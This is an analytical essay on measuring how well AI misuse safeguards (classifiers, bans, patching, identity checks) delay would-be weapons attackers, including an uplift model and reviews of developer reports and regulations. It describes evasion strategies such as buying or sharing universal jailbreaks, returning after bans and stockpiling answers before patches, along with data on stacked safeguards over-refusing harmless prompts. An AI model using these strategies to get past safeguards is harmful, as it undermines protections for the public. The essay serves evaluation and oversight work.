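Combining several cautious estimates can produce a figure that describes almost nobody. Suppose an attacker has to find a jailbreak, return after a ban and work around a patch. On each task, one attacker in ten needs 10 hours and the rest need 50. The average total is 138 hours, but an evaluator who adds up the quickest tenth's time for each task gets 30 hours.

How conservative the 30-hour sum is depends on how attackers' speeds at the three tasks are related. If speed at one task is unrelated to speed at the others, only one attacker in a thousand is quick at all three. The quickest tenth of attackers would then need up to 110 hours in total, and the 30-hour figure would be far too low. If the same people are quick at everything, one in ten finishes in 30 hours.

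The example safety case makes this hard to find out because a separate red team carries out the ban evaluation, so nobody can see whether people who find jailbreaks quickly also return quickly after a ban. Having some testers take part in both evaluations would provide that evidence, even if most testers took part in only one.

An exaggerated risk estimate may also lead a developer to add safeguards that burden customers. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the main model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts when it had no added safeguards. Separate measurements of seven safeguards predicted that all seven together would refuse 60%, but they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no single safeguard had refused. The test used old models and prompts that resembled harmful ones, so ordinary customers of a current system would probably see far fewer refusals. It still shows that measuring safeguards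 separately can understate their total burden, just as it can overstate their total protection.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report rejects extremely restrictive measures whose drawbacks are out of proportion to their benefits. This principle is reasonable, but applying it requires some estimate of the benefits. If an evaluation assumes a ban has no effect because nobody has tested it, the developer should test it before concluding that the ban is worthless or that it needs stricter identity checks.

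An evaluator can avoid excessive caution by carrying the full distribution of each measurement through the calculation. A computer draws a search time, a return time and a repair time for each of many simulated attackers and adds the three together. The evaluator then applies the cautious percentile only once, to the total. In the example, this gives 110 hours if the three times are unrelated and 30 hours if they are perfectly correlated. The method uses all the data, but it can look more precise than it is because someone still has to choose the correlation. Drawing the three times independently repeats the mistake of multiplying failure rates.

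A simpler method is sensitivity analysis, in which the evaluator changes one assumption at a time and checks whether the decision changes. If the developer needs at least 60 hours of delay to stay below its risk threshold, the decision depends on the correlation between the speeds, so more tests are worthwhile. If it needs only 20 hours, even the most cautious total is enough, and the correlation doesn't affect the decision. But changing one assumption at a time can miss a problem that appears only when two are wrong together, such as slow detection combined with stockpiled answers. The evaluator should therefore also change assumptions together when the same cause could make them wrong.

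A developer can also make a test more realistic. In the example safety case, testers may submit an answer for grading every five minutes, with no penalty if it is wrong, whereas a real novice who acted on a wrong answer might lose days. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could penalise wrong submissions heavily, which would make the test somewhat less conservative. This works only if the testers don't already know the right answers, and regular testers will eventually see the same questions again.

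In 2025, Anthropic said that confident numerical statements about the risk of catastrophe were not yet feasible. It argued instead that its safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. This qualitative approach avoids false precision, but evaluators can't tell from "significant" whether a stricter identity check is worth its burden on honest customers. GovAI outlines an intermediate approach, in which evaluators combine results into broad "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. Broad levels suit the quality of today's evidence, provided the evaluator publishes the underlying measurements and doesn't let a strong result for blocking make up for an untested ban.

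## Turning the measurements into an estimate of risk

Sixty extra hours of work to evade safeguards would probably stop someone willing to spend one week on an attack, but would hardly matter to someone willing to spend two years. To turn a cautious estimate of those hours into an estimate of risk, a developer also needs to know how many people try, how long they keep trying, how their chance of success grows over time, and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in their uplift model.

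### The uplift model in words and symbols

The model compares the expected damage per year if the developer releases its assistant with safeguards to the expected damage per year if no assistant is available. In each case, the expected damage is the number of attempts per year, times the average chance of success, times the damage per success. The difference is the uplift, or the risk that releasing the assistant adds.

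In the calculation, safeguards only delay the attacker. He needs the same answers as he would from an unguarded assistant, and each answer helps him just as much, but he gets them later because he spends time evading the safeguards.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
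| f(t) | Probability density of the time t that attackers are willing to invest | Threat experts |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Threat experts |
| p₁(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities |
| p₂(t) | Chance of success after time t with the guarded assistant | Calculated |
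| Q | Harmful requests per day that an attacker makes of an unguarded assistant | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| r | Number of requests answered so far | Runs from zero upwards |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red-team and ban evaluations |

If R₀ is the annual risk with no assistant and R₂ is the annual risk with the guarded one, the uplift U is

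U = R₂ − R₀

R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

Each integral averages the chance of success over attackers who give up at different times. The last equation supplies p₂ by shifting the curve for the unguarded assistant:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day, so he gets 30 answers in ten days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds five days, his chance of success on day 15 is the same as it would have been on day ten without them.

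The second equation appears to contain a misprint. It uses p₁, the curve for the unguarded assistant, where the definitions require p₀. As printed, it makes U the risk with safeguards minus the risk without them. If safeguards only cause delay, that difference can never be positive, so every release would look safe. Anyone who copies the equations into a spreadsheet should correct this.

### A worked example

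Suppose an attack needs 60 answers and an attacker gets three a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. Attackers spend four hours a day on evasion, so 40 hours of evasion adds ten days. Suppose also that the time attackers are willing to keep trying follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still trying after t days is exp(−t/30). For simplicity, assume nobody can succeed before the 60th answer.

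The last two columns of the table also assume that ten people start each year, that 1% of those who get all 60 answers succeed, and that one attack per century would succeed if no assistant existed. These numbers are invented too.

| Evasion time | Days to finish | Share who persist | Successes per century | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unguarded assistant) | 20 | 51% | 5.1 | 4.1 |
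| 40 hours, with no time added for bans | 30 | 37% | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 60 hours, with the cautious figure for bans | 35 | 31% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 hours, with the average figure for bans | 45 | 22% | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The three evasion times come from the tester who spent 40 hours searching and incurred five would-be bans. All three rows use the same search, so changing the estimated time lost per ban is enough to move the share from 37% to 31% or 22%. If the developer's limit were two added attacks per century, it could release the assistant under the average estimate of the time lost per ban but not under the cautious one.

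A developer in that position could run the whole distribution of return times through the model. If each of the ten people in the ban evaluation always took as long to return as they did in the test, their totals would range from 60 to 220 hours, and an average of 24% of attackers would persist. This is higher than the 22% calculated from the average return time because quick attackers add more to the risk than slow ones take away. The 24% figure corresponds to about 1.4 added attacks per century, which is under the limit. However, the calculation leaves out illegal routes and relies on only ten testers.

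The result depends even more on attackers' patience, which nobody has measured. If attackers persist for an average of 30 days before giving up, 60 hours of evasion cuts the number who finish by 39%. The cut is 22% if the average is 60 days and 78% if it is ten. An exponential distribution also implies that everyone eventually gives up. If one attacker in ten never does, at least 10% will persist however long evasion takes, and those who never give up may well be the most dangerous.

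The share of attackers who persist also depends on how hours are converted to days. It rises from 37% to 43% if an attacker spends eight hours a day on evasion, because 40 hours then takes five days.

### Where the assumptions fail for bans and patches

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but say all can be made conservative. Bans and patches make each assumption harder to justify.

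| Assumption | How it can fail for bans and patches | Effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | A quick attacker finishes before a ban or patch takes effect | Too low |
| A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly | A public jailbreak attracts attempts while it is open; known bans may discourage them | Either way |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks and account sellers, but a patch prompted by one attacker also stops others | Either way |
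| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Money can replace time; a ban can lead to a police report | Either way |
| Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Someone who expects a ban or patch asks for the most useful things first | Usually too low |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | An attacker stockpiles answers before the nightly patch | Too low |

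The fixed number of daily requests matters most for patching. In the earlier example, evasion took 800 hours for an attacker limited to three answers a day, but 40 for one who stockpiled all 60 answers on the first day. The 800 hours add 200 days, so only 0.07% of attackers persist, compared with 37% of those who stockpile. Stockpiling therefore makes the estimated risk more than 500 times as high, even though the classifiers, patches and patching speed are the same.

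Anthropic raised the same possibility in its 2025 safeguards report, suggesting that non-experts might get a good plan from a model in a short time and then carry it out over a longer period without the model's help. Anthropic thought ongoing advice would be far more useful to them, but it had no confident view of how likely this shorter route was and provisionally left it out of its main analysis. A developer using the uplift model would do better to run it with and without this route and report both results.

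The independence assumption fails when attackers share what they find. Suppose ten people are planning separate attacks. One spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it on a forum, where the other nine see it immediately. If the developer doesn't patch it, the nine face almost no delay, and about 50% of the ten persist instead of 37%. If the developer patches it that night, the nine each get three answers and then have to search for a new jailbreak. The red team in the example safety case can use public jailbreaks, which captures some of this effect, but only if someone posts one during the test.

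Dependence between attempts also changes how the harm is distributed. If ten attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1 whether or not the attempts are related. If they are independent, the chance of two or more successes is about 0.4%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance of ten successes is 1%. Multiplying a by D does not show this difference, which matters if ten simultaneous attacks would overwhelm hospitals or emergency services.

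The assumption about requests also keeps the attacker working with the guarded assistant, however slow it becomes. In the 800-hour case, the equations give fewer than 0.01 successful attacks per century, compared with one if no assistant existed, which implies that releasing the assistant prevents attacks. In reality, an attacker who finds the assistant too slow can go back to textbooks. An evaluator should therefore never let p₂ fall below p₀ for the same amount of time, so that strong safeguards can reduce the uplift to zero but not below it.

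The model also leaves out police reports and the lower quality of some jailbroken answers, which makes its estimate too high. A developer can treat these omissions as a margin of safety, but should not assume they cancel out the effects of stockpiling or bought accounts, because nobody has measured either.

### A sudden failure of all safeguards

The risk estimate can change after release, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate the worst case. Simulated attackers start at random times, and from a chosen date a universal jailbreak defeats every safeguard. An attacker who is partway through keeps his progress. He moves to the point on the unguarded curve where his chance of success is the same and continues from there. After many runs, the developer can see how quickly the annualised risk rises.

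In the paper's example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it seems to have plenty of time.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month starts when it identifies the excess risk, so the developer has two months to notice. If a secret jailbreak goes undetected for 60 days, as in the earlier example, nearly all of that time has passed before the developer starts to respond.

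Neither period is a finding about real systems. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary and describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The simulation also adds three assumptions:

- The assistant without working safeguards is no more dangerous than the unguarded assistant in the developer's tests.
- How fast an attacker's chance of success grows depends only on his current chance and on which assistant is available.
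- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for a jailbreak that makes the news. If publicity doubles the number of attempts, the risk will cross the threshold sooner. The published pseudo-code also seems to count progress made before the jailbreak twice when combining it with later progress, which would overstate the risk. Anyone reusing the code should check this step.

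The argument works only if attacks take much longer than the response. In the worked example, an attacker who starts on the day the jailbreak appears has all 60 answers 20 days later. A one-month response would come ten days too late, even if the developer noticed the jailbreak immediately. An attacker who already has 45 answers needs only five more days.

The problem is far worse for an attack that takes three days. Everyone who starts in the first 27 days can finish before the month ends, and the developer may learn of the jailbreak from the damage. Since Clymer and colleagues leave such harms an open question, a developer facing them would have to show that its safeguards rarely fail, or restrict access before release.

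### Can such risks be quantified?

In May 2025, while Clymer and colleagues were proposing a numerical threshold, Anthropic chose a qualitative standard. It reasoned that the risk of AI helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon could not be quantified from solid real-world statistics. No one had yet shown empirically that AI would give such help.

UK AISI argues for quantifying risk because a developer that can set a threshold on a measured quantity can make release decisions openly, and others can check them. But it also presents the uplift model as one of several approaches. Others include arguing that an assistant is too weak to cause the harm and making society better able to withstand it.

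The best-documented estimate of the biological risk relies on uncertain inputs. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) multiplies six quantities, including how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. He estimates that, with no further safeguards, an AI system that helped people plan an attack and enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his risk model, and their median estimates were similar, at 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it.

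Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than 80. In the worked example, using the average cost of a ban instead of the cautious one changes the share who persist by a factor of only 1.4, so even a perfect ban evaluation would barely narrow an estimate of absolute risk. Righetti also notes that experts have long disagreed about whether to apply such calculations to terrorism, and that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

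Anthropic's caution about absolute risk is well founded. But the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when an evaluator calculates the fraction of the unguarded risk that the safeguards remove. In the worked example, that fraction is 39% with 60 hours of evasion and 57% with 100 hours. It still depends on how patient attackers are and how they use the answers they get. The fraction is enough to compare two identity checks or decide whether faster patching is worth the money, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

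A qualitative standard also depends on inputs that are difficult to estimate. Anthropic said it would reconsider its safeguards if there were significant changes in how long someone needs access to the AI model, how many potential attackers there are, or how complex the path to harm is. The uplift model uses the first two directly, and the third affects the success curves. The main difference is that a developer using the uplift model has to write down a number for each, which outsiders can then dispute.

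Some of those numbers can only come from expert judgement. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the link between what a model can do and the risk it creates is too complex to calculate directly, so the method asks experts to estimate it, as the nuclear power industry does in similar cases. Experts may not expect risk to rise in proportion to capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a laboratory trial found a fivefold improvement from using AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. A developer that put the fivefold improvement directly into p₁ would estimate a much higher risk than these forecasters did.

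### Other estimates that include safeguards

Most quantitative work on misuse leaves safeguards out. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) finds that current AI improves the odds of success for most of the attack types it models, but it assumes that attackers can access the AI and that defences don't improve. Two other projects include safeguards, but neither measures how well they work.

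The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity in 2025. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With the same AI capability, it fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and took measures against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

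The experts expected the whole package to remove about 90% of the added risk. The published summary doesn't separate the effect of jailbreak safeguards from that of DNA screening, which might account for most of the reduction. A developer therefore can't use the 0.4% as evidence that its own safeguards work.

The other project covers cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm that a model would add if the developer offered it to the public, then multiply it by an exposure factor for each more restricted way of offering it:

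exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Public access has an exposure of 1. An evaluator could use the false acceptance rate of an identity check to help estimate access, the loss of quality in jailbroken answers to estimate capability retained, and the results from planted accounts to estimate detection failure. Stolen keys would count as leakage. The formula has no term for the hours it takes to evade a safeguard, so an evaluator would first have to work out how many attackers that delay stops.

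Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion in harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5%. If attackers behaved like those in the worked example, evading the safeguards would have to take roughly 500 hours, although people who send phishing emails in bulk probably behave very differently.

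The 1.5% target is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the target falls from about 7% to 0.7%. The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. For biological attacks, the researchers found the evidence too thin to propose any figure.

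They also had no measurements of safeguards, so they assumed that classifiers and refusals alone would leave 45% to 60% of the exposure, depending on the attacker. For access limited to verified customers, they assumed 0.1% would remain for low-skilled criminals and 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate users. With those assumptions, the filtered public service still adds $39 billion of harm a year and the verified one only $0.3 billion. The researchers describe the exposure figures as uncited priors and targets for an audit, so a developer can't cite the $0.3 billion as evidence that its own identity checks are good enough.

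Multiplying the four factors can understate exposure if they are related. Leakage is easier to interpret because the formula adds it separately. Suppose access is 10%, capability retained 70%, throughput 50% and detection failure 30%. Their product is about 1%, which meets the 1.5% target. If stolen keys then add 2%, the total is about 3%. Because the stolen keys alone exceed the target, the developer can't reach it by improving the identity check, the classifiers or the bans. It has to prevent key theft or cut off stolen keys sooner.

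## Checking a developer's claims before and after release

Outside reviewers usually start from a published document, such as a safeguards report or a new model's system card. The numbers in it may be accurate without supporting the claims beside them. For example, a developer might measure how often an old classifier blocks known jailbreaks, then claim that its new product would delay an attacker for months. Reviewers can use seven questions to find such gaps.

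| Question | Sound answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | A novice needs at least 60 hours to get 60 listed requests answered | The safeguards are robust |
| Who is the attacker? | A novice with up to $30,000, who can buy accounts | Malicious users |
| What did the testers attack? | The model, classifiers and settings on sale, on every product | A research version, or the model without its classifiers |
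| What happened to their accounts? | Each would-be ban added a measured number of hours | The developer exempted testers from bans but still counts bans as protection |
| What did the test measure? | Hours to get the whole set answered | Share of a fixed list of prompts blocked |
| How cautious is the figure? | It describes the quickest tenth of attackers, with a confidence limit, by a method chosen in advance | It is the average of ten testers |
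| Who checked it? | The people who found the jailbreaks attacked the launch version again | The developer reports that it fixed every finding |

A document can contain enough evidence for one claim but not for another. Suppose outsiders spend 500 hours attacking the launch version, but the developer never closes their accounts. Their result supports a claim about how long jailbreaks take to find, but not a claim about bans. If the document has no information on a question, the reviewer should record the gap and ask the developer, who may have the evidence but be keeping it confidential.

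### Anthropic's report of May 2025

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic claims that universal jailbreaks have become much harder to find or obtain, which is narrower than claiming that the model is safe. When Anthropic committed to these safeguards, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. Company policy at the time of the report required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, not covering every path or stopping every attack. In its announcement of the same measures, Anthropic says they don't aim to stop jailbreaks that aren't universal, or to keep people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

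The attacker is a person or group with a basic science or engineering background who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic counts any harm beyond what attackers could do with tools available in 2023. This baseline is demanding because the company can't discount help that attackers could get from rival models since then.

The main argument covers four ways of getting lasting help from the model.

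| What the attacker does | Why Anthropic expects this to be rare | Published tests | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a public jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find and quick to fix | Red-teaming, automated attacks, retraining on old attacks, a trial with novices | How often one will be available, and whether the company will notice |
| Finds a private jailbreak | He would have to be well ahead of bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks | Search times in the public challenge | That others would soon find it too |
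| Buys a jailbreak | The seller must avoid buyers who would report it, and the purchase could expose the attacker | None on sales | That these conditions rarely occur together |
| Abuses trusted access | Staff vet organisations, monitor their use and watch for leaked keys | None on vetting or stolen keys | That these checks would stop him |

All four arguments depend on redacted material. Anthropic consulted Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and others about the threat, but it keeps the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders can't check its reasons for thinking an attacker would need dozens of answers rather than five. The company also withholds its account of how the safeguards work on partners' platforms, so readers can't tell whether a patch reaches all of those platforms.

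The evidence on public jailbreaks includes tests of the classifiers Anthropic was preparing to release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts, which applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. About 30 prompts got through, and a reviewer should ask whether they shared a technique that also works on other questions. The classifiers blocked only 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two outside test sets. Both sets leave out the most hazardous questions, so these figures are not alarming, but they also don't show how well the classifiers cover the real threat.

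Anthropic also tested whether a jailbroken model is still useful. It gave 24 people with no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had the guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even with an extra day to make up for technical problems. The unguarded-model group did significantly better than both. This is good evidence that this jailbreak badly damaged the model's answers, but a trial with groups of eight could easily miss a moderate benefit. Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks have the same effect.

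The public challenge supports the argument about private jailbreaks. Even people who had answers to seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one. At that pace, 36 answers would take 108 hours. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from a grader, which a real attacker would not have. However, the challenge used earlier classifiers, and Anthropic acknowledges that it might be easier to get answers to the questions an attacker needs.

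The argument about buying jailbreaks is weaker, because the novice in the example safety case has enough money to outbid Anthropic's top reward of $26,000, and a seller could sell the same jailbreak several times. A reviewer should ask what Anthropic's planned checks of black-market prices have found. Anthropic's conclusion that abuse of trusted access is unlikely may well be right, but an outside reader cannot check it.

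Anthropic also considers theft of the model's weights and attackers who ask only harmless-looking questions. It thinks the second is unlikely because it designed the classifiers to block such attempts, but a test is needed to show whether they do.

Account bans are not among the six measures in Anthropic's plan, though its baseline standard for less capable models already required the company to enforce its usage policy. The report therefore doesn't credit bans with any hours and doesn't need to evaluate them. A reviewer who wanted to credit them would need new measurements.

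### What the 2026 documents disclose

OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra rely on refusals, blocks and bans to hinder people seeking biological or chemical weapons. The model's system card describes these measures in some detail, and OpenAI said in its announcement before the launch that a response team investigates new jailbreaks around the clock.

| Safeguard | What OpenAI discloses | What an outsider could measure |
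|---|---|---|
| Bans | Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may get automated and sometimes human review, with responses from extra monitoring to a ban | Share of planted accounts banned, and the harmful answers they got first |
| Verification | Organisations apply for sensitive capabilities, and individuals can verify their identity for cyber access | Hours a banned tester needs to regain each level of access |
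| Patching | OpenAI reran old jailbreaks and put mitigations in place for new ones | Time from a report to a patch that survives a second attack |

The card's description of these safeguards doesn't include how often misuse is caught, how quickly banned users return, or how long jailbreaks take to patch. A safety case based on the public card therefore couldn't claim that bans or patching delay misuse by any number of hours.

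OpenAI can also move a suspicious account to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses more dual-use requests. This probably harms innocent users less than a ban would. But it protects only while the attacker keeps using that account, so its value, like a ban's, depends on how long the attacker takes to return with another one. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can send an identifier for each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business. A reviewer could get a tester banned through one such business, then check whether she can regain access through another.

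Regaining a trusted account would be worth much more to an attacker than regaining an ordinary one. OpenAI tested Astra on writing code that proves a vulnerability can be exploited. The model completed 2.4% of tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to use the programme. A ban evaluation should therefore test separately whether banned users can regain each kind of access, and include attempts to borrow a member's login.

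Four private organisations tested Astra for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much ability the model keeps. The testers could see which safeguard had blocked them, which gave them an advantage over real attackers. But OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent. If they spent 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as about one jailbreak per 330 hours, at 95% confidence. A reviewer would also want to see the near misses, because a jailbreak too narrow to meet the criteria might still unlock one important step.

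OpenAI says it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Before crediting this claim, a reviewer needs to know what share of attacks beat both. SecureBio found that one guarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol.

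Anthropic's 2026 ban counts don't show what share of misusers it caught, and its reported 99% block rate for the Fable 5 technique doesn't show how long an attacker would need to adapt the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind offered no concrete way to report jailbreaks, which would make it difficult even to measure how long the company takes to patch one.

### What policies and laws ask for

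Anthropic's 2025 policy, as the company quotes it, required Anthropic to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep the system from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy's examples were rapid patching, reports to law enforcement and keeping the necessary logs. The criterion did not specify a number of days, but it covered finding jailbreaks as well as fixing them. A developer that measures its response time from when a report arrives has therefore not shown that it finds jailbreaks promptly.

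Under the same policy, Anthropic had to state in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk. The company lists seven things it will monitor, from the threat model to the effectiveness of its bounty, but sets no numerical threshold for any of them. It describes its possible responses as illustrations, not commitments. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so a reviewer should check the wording in force before holding a newer model to the 2025 criteria.

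Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level, such as Astra, needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI publishes only a summary of the internal report they use. The word "sufficiently" is open to wide interpretation, so a reviewer should ask what result would have led the company to delay the launch.

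The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply, and its rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking, and judge the remaining risk with a safety margin that allows for attackers getting around those safeguards. They must also justify their decision to release in a report to the EU's AI Office. The Code's measure on safeguards lists access for vetted users as an example, but sets no deadline for patching jailbreaks and no minimum catch rate for account bans.

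Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar vagueness in companies' own policies. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved technical problems. The scores measure what companies promise, not what they do, and predate Anthropic's rewrite.

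Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Vague wording now matters legally because California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to patch severe jailbreaks within ten days would be much easier to enforce than one to patch them "as appropriate".

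### When to reopen an assessment

A developer can calculate before release how much its safeguards can weaken without making the risk too high. In the earlier worked example, evasion has to take at least about 65 hours to stay within the limit of two added attacks per century. Suppose the cautious estimate at launch is 80 hours, with 40 hours of searching and eight hours to return after each of five bans. The developer then stays within its limit until returning after a ban takes less than about five hours. If it sets the trigger at six hours, it has some time to react.

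| Change | What to watch | What it could do | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New access route | New products, cloud platforms and features such as fine-tuning | Let users in without the tested checks or classifiers | Ban and jailbreak tests on that route |
| Slower patching | Exposure windows, including jailbreaks still open | Make each jailbreak worth more answers | The estimate of evasion cost |
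| Cheaper accounts | Market prices, and how fast testers return | Cut the delay from each ban | The ban evaluation |
| Public universal jailbreak | Days on which one is open | Remove the search time until a patch holds | The patch test, and a search of past traffic |
| More capable model | Answers needed for each path to harm | Let attackers finish before safeguards take effect | The threat analysis and everything that depends on it |

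Small changes in patching speed can greatly affect how long an attacker must search for jailbreaks. In the 60-answer example, if jailbreaks stay open for ten days instead of six, the attacker needs two of them instead of four, which cuts the search from 160 hours to 80.

A more capable model can invalidate the assessment even if it is just as hard to jailbreak. Suppose a new model gives the same help in 30 answers instead of 60, so that the attack would take ten days without safeguards. Even if evading the safeguards still takes 80 hours, the assistant now adds about 2.7 attacks per century, up from 1.6, and exceeds the limit. Evasion would probably take less than 80 hours, because an attacker who sends fewer requests gives the developer fewer chances to ban him.

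Anthropic estimates that public universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in five to ten, or less, and this estimate could also be used to decide when to start a review. One day in five is about 18 days a quarter, so a review could start on the 19th day. Anthropic says only that it could consider costly remedies if such jailbreaks were available far more often than it expects.

New products can appear within weeks of a launch. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its system card on 22 September, and added always-on agents powered by Astra a week later. The cheaper models have the safeguards designed for GPT-5.6, so Astra's results don't carry over to them. In one test of biology jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of the attacks, Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. An attacker may prefer the model easiest to jailbreak if it is capable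 enough for his purpose.

Regular reviews alone would be too slow, because an attacker in the worked example could collect all 60 answers within 20 days of a jailbreak becoming public. Anthropic committed to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, and to consider the same factors before it releases a new model, product or form of access. Under the EU Code, signatories generally update their reports on their most capable models every six months. The European Commission also requires signatories to list foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and to update the report if one of them occurs. If these conditions included numeric thresholds, such as a six-hour return time, everyone would know in advance what would require an update.

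### Confidentiality and outside scrutiny

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. If attackers know that the third flag leads to a ban, they can stop after two. A published jailbreak is dangerous until every product has a working patch, and published vetting rules would help people who invent organisations to pass them. But most of the measurements a reviewer needs would give attackers little help. A developer can publish its catch rate, its exposure windows and the number of hours its testers spent without revealing any prompts or thresholds. Return times are more sensitive, because a low figure could encourage banned users to try again, so a developer might publish a range and show a reviewer the full data.

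Reviewers can examine the secret material under controlled conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest methods that other industries already use, including temporary accounts, document rooms on company premises and logs of which files a visitor opened. They note that outside access still risks leaks and takes staff time, but think companies can probably manage both.

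Their proposals concern tests of what a model can do, and go as far as letting evaluators inspect and retrain the model. That access would help someone searching for jailbreaks, but it wouldn't show how quickly staff close an account. To check bans and patches, an evaluator needs the case records, the release logs and enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and another evaluator had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With that little time, most of a test that runs accounts for two months has to take place after release.

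After release, signatories to the EU Code must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

Some of these protections need adjusting for tests of bans and patches. The European Commission forbids signatories from training their models on evaluators' test data without permission, but developers often patch a new jailbreak by retraining a classifier on it. Evaluators who want to measure how long a patch takes should therefore give that permission in advance. They should also agree in writing that an ordinary ban during the test is not retaliation.

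Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full reports, with redactions only where national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary. This is a sensible compromise if the office has people who can check the evidence. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If the office has too few skilled reviewers, a developer could meet its duty to disclose without anyone testing its claims. Reviewers also need to be free to publish which claims they do and don't accept, even when they can't publish the evidence.
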